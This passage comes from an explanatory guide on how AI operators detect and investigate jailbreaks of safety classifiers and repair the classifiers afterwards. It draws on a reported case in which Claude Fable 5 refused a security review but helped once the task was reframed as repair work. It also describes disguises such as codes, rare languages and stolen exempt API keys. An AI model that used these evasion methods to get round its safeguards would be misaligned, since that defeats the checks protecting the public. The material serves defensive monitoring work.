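Some people who find an evasion publish or sell it instead of claiming a bounty. Companies look for these methods through threat intelligence, which is information about attackers gathered from outside the company's own systems. Anthropic pays specialist firms to search public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction. The firms also look for leaked API keys, the passwords that let a program use the model. Keys from customers whom Anthropic has exempted from its live classifiers matter most, because a thief can use them to get prohibited answers without evading the classifiers.

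Prices on these markets can show whether the bounty is high enough. If a universal jailbreak sold for $100,000, a finder would have little reason to report it for $26,000. Anthropic said it would compare its payments with what jailbreaks are worth and might raise them.

In the same report, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, a harmful project lasting 90 days would include 9 to 18 days on which such a jailbreak was available. The prediction depends on Anthropic noticing each jailbreak quickly and fixing it. It also leaves out private jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks a jailbreak sold on the black market is unlikely to stay secret, since any buyer could report it and claim the bounty. This argument is convincing for a jailbreak with fifty buyers, but much less so for one with a single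 buyer who intends to use it.

Claims on forums need checking because a reported jailbreak may not be real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's reply that it wasn't real. The operator can try a reported method in an isolated copy of the system before counting it as a classifier failure. If it works, staff can add it to the planted cases and use the date of the first post to work out how long the monitoring had to detect it.

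A search that finds no evasion method is weak evidence that none exists. People with a working method have a good reason to keep it secret, because the operator will try to block any method that becomes public.

### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, an outside report of an evasion led to a dispute that took two of Anthropic's models offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released them on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

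Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested whether the models would find security flaws in software. Anthropic shared their paper with Katie Moussouris, a security expert who founded Luta Security. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source programs with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs.

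Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon called government officials on the evening of June 11 to share its findings, and that at least five other companies contacted the administration. An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't disclose those discussions. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

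Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic says it received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

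Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a copy of the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia could obtain the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. The evidence for that suspicion is not public, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

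The fullest official account of the order came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified to Congress. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. The two accounts are compatible, but they don't establish how much the report influenced the decision.

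The two sides also disagreed about how serious the evasion was. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor flaws that were already known. In a later post, it added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company gave other models the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had only entered the safety margin, where the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless.

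David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, rejected this view. According to Tom's Hardware, he argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious, and he said Anthropic had refused to fix it. Moussouris agreed with Anthropic, telling Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the software flaws Amazon reported, because an attacker gains little from Fable 5 if a much weaker model gives the same help. It is weaker evidence about the method, because Fable 5 would be most useful to an attacker on flaws that other models can't find, and Anthropic describes no test of the method on code with such flaws.

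Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not state how many attempts this figure is based on or how much they varied. An operator would need about 300 varied attempts with no failures to claim a block rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. The figure also covers only one known method, so, like the 75% in the planted test, it does not estimate the classifier's recall. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

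The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. If the invented service handled 2,000,000 coding exchanges a day, wrongly blocking another 0.5% of them would affect 10,000 exchanges a day. Before the fix, Luta Security had warned that any attempt to block this behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, who need it to repair code and test the repairs. Anthropic reduced the disruption by sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, so users get an answer instead of a refusal.

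The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. In their Reuters report on Lutnick's letter, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write that Anthropic had agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity and that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. According to DW, Anthropic also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic has since opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5.

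The case could also have served as a test of Anthropic's monitoring. In its statement on the order, Anthropic said it relied on thorough monitoring to quickly detect and shut down any attack that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers used a method that got past them within three days of the launch. Anthropic didn't say in its posts on the case whether its monitoring had detected those exchanges before Amazon called the White House. An operator in this position can look up the researchers' accounts and check what each layer recorded, and when. If Anthropic is right that the work was routine and defensive, a monitor that recorded the exchanges but ranked them too low for review would have worked as intended.

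## Investigating a suspected evasion and closing the gap

An alert from an offline monitor, or an outside report like Amazon's, usually gives the operator one suspicious exchange. Staff first have to save the evidence, which may soon disappear. They then have to decide whether the exchange was harmful, find out which layer failed and why, and judge how serious the failure is. If the evasion method still works on the live service, the operator can suspend the account or lower the threshold for that subject while the investigation continues.

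### Confirming the case and its cause

Staff should stop the deletion of the suspected conversation and of the account's other traffic, as far as the customer's contract allows. If the operator deletes text after 30 days, a conversation from 27 days ago will be gone in three. Staff also need the record of scores, thresholds and versions, and working copies of the classifier and the language model as they were on the day of the conversation. Without these, they may be unable to reproduce the failure. They should write down when the company first learned of the case, because legal deadlines may run from then.

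Reviewers then judge whether the answer gave prohibited help. If it didn't, the exchange doesn't count as a miss. Technical answers need a specialist reviewer, since a recipe with the wrong quantities can look more dangerous to a layperson than it is.

To find the layer that failed, staff send the same request through an isolated copy of the system. They should do this many times, because a language model's output is partly random. A method that works one time in ten has about a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, so 20 failures don't rule it out. The retest and the stored record together usually narrow down the cause.

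| What the record and the retest show | Probable cause | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| No valid score | Malfunction, such as a timeout | The software around the classifier |
| A score above the threshold, but no block | Malfunction of the block | The software that stops the answer |
| An account exempt from the classifier | Misused or stolen access | The exemption |
| A low score, and also a low score for the same question in plain words | Ordinary error | The classifier's coverage of the subject |
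| A low score, but a high score for the same question in plain words | Evasion | The classifier's handling of the disguise |

For the last two rows, staff rewrite the request without its unusual wording and score it again. If the original scored 0.12 and the plain version scores 0.97, the wording lowered the score. This doesn't prove intent to evade, since someone may write in a rare language because they speak it. Thirty refused versions of the same question in the account's history would be much better evidence.

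A classifier malfunction can be as urgent as an evasion. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it would consider an outage of its output classifiers worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available, if the model answered harmful questions during the outage. This ranking is reasonable because during an outage people need no skill to get an answer, and they don't have to use a disguise that could reduce its quality.

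### Anthropic's draft severity scale

A team with several open cases must decide which to fix first. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its partners on the scale include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score the jailbreak method on four axes.

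| Axis | Question | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the method take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | An expert has to sort good outputs from bad | The model works at expert level, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or tasks |
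| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models does a working attack take? | The user does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the method? | A trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic gives examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough by itself, no quick fix exists, or the method becomes worse when combined with other unfixed weaknesses.

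Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In one scenario, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool can. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. In another scenario, a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today. Every security scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, although the model did the same thing. An operator should therefore record the date of each rating and the tools used for comparison, and rate old cases again when those tools change.

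The scale has no axis for the number of people already using the method. Two methods with the same four scores get the same provisional level, even if only the reporter has used one and 300 accounts have used the other. The closest axis, discoverability, measures how easily attackers could get the method. Assessors could use their discretion to raise the level for a method in wide use, but the draft includes no instruction to do so.

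*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes four different axes for the US government. Universality and unlocks roughly match breadth and capability gain. Depth covers whether the method survives long conversations and tasks the model carries out by itself. Diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the method, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt. This is closer to a count of users, but it still describes potential use. CNAS also recommends that government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, which would help establish the capability gain. The operator has to search its own traffic to find out how many people have used a method.

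### Searching back from a confirmed case

In a look-back search, staff use the confirmed exchange to find earlier uses of the same method. They should remove the question from the request and search for what remains, such as a distinctive passage or an unusual structure, because searching for the subject alone would mostly find people who asked a similar question in an ordinary way. Comparing embeddings can find reworded copies, and searching the answers can find cases in which the user changed the request but asked for the same odd format.

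On the invented service, 30 days of stored exchanges total 300 million. Suppose the search returns 2,400 candidates, which reviewers read in 120 hours, or 20 reviewer days. They confirm 310 uses from 42 accounts. Five of these accounts belong to staff testers and bounty participants, which leaves 37. Reviewers can start with the accounts that used the method most, since a user who got 140 answers may have completed a project that a user with one answer could barely start.

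The earliest match helps date the first use, but only within the stored period. Suppose people began using the method 45 days ago, but the operator keeps text for only 30 days. The search finds uses on every stored day, so the operator can conclude only that use began at least 30 days ago.

If the earliest match were 12 days old and the search found none in the 18 days before it, the operator could reasonably estimate that use began about 12 days ago. However, the search may have missed earlier use if someone deleted the conversation or worded the method very differently.

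Some records outlast the text of ordinary exchanges. If the operator keeps flagged exchanges longer, it may find a failed attempt from 47 days ago that contains the same passage. That would show that somebody was already trying the method then, although not when it first worked. The date of a forum post about the method is similar evidence. Stored scores can also show that the accounts were active 45 days ago, but not what their users asked.

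Incomplete dates also affect the average time from first use to detection. Suppose an operator has found five evasions, after 3 days, 8 days, 12 days, at least 30 days and at least 30 days. Entering the last two as exactly 30 gives an average of 16.6 days, which is too low if either went undetected for longer. The median is 12 days in any case, so it is the better figure to report, though it covers only the evasions that somebody eventually found.

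### Repairing the classifier from a few examples

One confirmed case is not enough for retraining, because the classifier may learn only the case's exact wording. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied a remedy they call jailbreak proliferation. A language model summarises how a confirmed case works, then writes many variants that apply the same method to other harmful requests. Developers then train the classifier on these variants and on harmless requests.

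The researchers used six known evasion strategies and generated 1,000 variants for each. They tested five ways of using this material to protect three chat models, each with Meta's Llama Guard 2 screening its input. Retraining the input classifier worked best. After the researchers had observed one successful example of each strategy, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions fell by 93.6%. Much of this improvement came from the variants. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded when they retrained only on the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when they added all the variants.

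The altered versions were still similar to the originals. For example, one strategy disguised requests in a code, and its altered version used a different code. The 93.6% is therefore evidence that a repair can survive small changes by attackers, but little evidence that it would stop a wholly new strategy. Simple text patterns, another of the five methods, also did well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on altered ones.

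Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly after retraining. However, the researchers used WildChat conversations both to train the classifier and to measure refusals, and they acknowledge that this probably helped keep refusals low. They also supplied the successful attacks themselves, whereas the operator of a live service would first have to find one.

Anthropic later tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming, split by date. Training on variants of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date makes the test more realistic, because a real repair has to stop attacks that come after it. But the later prompts were written against the old classifier, so the test doesn't show what the same red-teamers would have tried against the new one.

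*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that updates itself, without a person first confirming the evasion, when a prompt's internal representation lies far from those of its training data. In the paper's tests, it recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and needed a median of two updates to reach its best block rate against a new attack.

A trigger of this kind can't respond to harmful requests that look ordinary. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on two new kinds of misinformation, and AdaptiveGuard never started an update for either. Its F1 score on one of them was 18.8%, compared with 99% for the paper's own system, which the Chinese security company Sangfor uses to maintain its commercial classifier.

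In Sangfor's system, security staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. They learn of some threats from customers' complaints or published research. The system also looks for stored conversations that are unusually far from the training data and groups similar ones. It sends a group to staff once the group has 30 members, so a method with fewer recognisable uses would not reach them this way.

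Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, the harmless examples are also about that subject, so the classifier can't succeed by blocking every mention of it. The current classifier classifies each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the classifier gets wrong or is uncertain about, along with some easy ones. In two tests, leaving out the easy examples lowered the F1 score by 8 to 9 points.

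The original classifier caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones in the test. After the repair, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. For one style of evasion, the original caught 97.4% of harmful requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless requests in the same style, a problem that an operator who looked only at recall would have missed. A second repair reduced those false positives to 1.7%.

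From April to June 2026, Sangfor's system repaired its defenses against 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training text, and staff took over. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so the results don't cover evasions that develop over a conversation. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and outsiders have not yet confirmed the production figures. Ming and colleagues have released nine test sets, which should make part of the work easier to check.

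### How long a repair takes

Anthropic says that adjusting its existing classifiers in response to a jailbreak often takes 1 to 10 days. An attack that reveals a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The choice between the two depends on whether the method is public, how well it works, how many questions it works on, what the repair would cost, and how it would affect legitimate users. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic says more generally that it aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks. Fable 5 returned with its new classifier 19 days after the shutdown.

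Faster training would hardly shorten the response to an evasion. Anthropic can create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but putting it into production may take days.

Ming and colleagues report that an ordinary repair takes 16 hours, or 24 when the classifier needs an extra round of training, including about two hours of human work. Manual repairs took 40 to 90 hours. They describe the new time as roughly a fifth of the old, but this is true only for the slower manual repairs, since 16 hours is 40% of the shortest manual time. These times are measured from when staff begin to confirm a threat, so they exclude the period when people used it unnoticed.

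If people use an evasion method 300 times a day on the invented service, the classifier misses another 3,000 exchanges during a ten-day repair and 18,000 during a 60-day repair. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may not be enough if a single answer can cause substantial harm. In that case, the operator may have to block the whole subject until the repair is ready, even though this also stops legitimate work.

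### Checking the repair

A repaired classifier will almost certainly block the case that prompted the repair, so blocking it is weak evidence that the repair worked. Staff should test the classifier on examples of the method that were not used in training. They could generate training variants from exchanges by 25 of the 37 accounts and test on exchanges by the other 12. Splitting by account matters because one user's attempts often share long passages. If staff split individual exchanges at random, the classifier might recognise passages from training without having learned the method.

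Staff should also have someone who hasn't seen the training examples try to adapt the method to get past the new classifier, since replaying stored attacks doesn't test whether a person could work around the repair.

The second check uses ordinary traffic. Suppose the repair doubles the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. On a set of 1,000 harmless questions, the expected number of flags would rise from 0.5 to 1, which nobody would notice. On a day of the invented service's traffic, flags would rise from 5,000 to 10,000. Running the new classifier in shadow mode for a day would reveal the increase, and reviewers could read a sample of the new flags to see how many were correct.

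A repair can still harm a small group of users without much changing the total number of flagged exchanges. Biology questions might make up 0.1% of traffic, or 10,000 exchanges a day. If the repair wrongly flagged another 3% of them, the total would rise by only 300, but biologists would notice. Staff therefore also need to test the classifier on harmless questions close to the subject of the repair. When Anthropic found more false alarms on advanced biology questions after retraining, it proposed adding harmless biology examples to the training data.

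The last check is whether earlier repairs still work. Sangfor releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Because each version is compared only with the one before it, a score could fall 25 points over five releases without breaking the rule. This didn't happen in the published series, where the score for the first threat was 96.7% after its repair and 96.2% five versions later. Comparing each new version with the best earlier score would prevent a slow decline.

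After the release, staff should repeat the look-back search on new traffic. If the search no longer finds the method, its users may have given up or moved to a version that the search doesn't recognise. Reading later conversations from the 37 accounts can help staff tell which happened.

Attackers may also try to exploit the repair process by sending many harmless requests that look like a new attack, hoping the operator will train the classifier to block them. This is one reason Ming and colleagues still require a person to confirm each threat before retraining starts.

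### What the operator has to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), these include a catastrophic risk that materializes and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A successful evasion is not by itself either of these, so a developer that finds a jailbreak before anyone has used it to cause harm would probably not have to report it under either category.

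Large developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to the think tank Brookings. The report must describe the incident, give its date and state whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. If the incident began before the period covered by stored data, the developer may only be able to date it as "at least 30 days ago". The public can also report incidents, through a system that California's Office of Emergency Services must set up under the bill, according to the copy published by the law firm Sidley.

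The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2, 2025. Enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can comply by following the European AI Office's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by another method. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

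ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies that sign the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days of becoming aware of it, if their model caused it or they reasonably suspect that it did. They must report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that they must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause, so a company that has preserved its records and identified the failed layer will have much of the material it needs for them.

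These deadlines start when the company learns of its model's role in the harm, so they never start if it doesn't find out. Suppose a user gets prohibited help from the model on day 0 and seriously harms someone's health a week later. If the company learns of the model's role on day 45, a report on day 60 would meet the EU Code's 15-day deadline.

Counts of reports can therefore favour companies with poor monitoring. If two companies each have ten reportable incidents, and one detects nine while the other detects one, the second will look safer in the official figures. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring companies to follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents. California's public reporting system can help in the same way. But both depend on someone outside the company noticing the harm and connecting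 it with an AI model.
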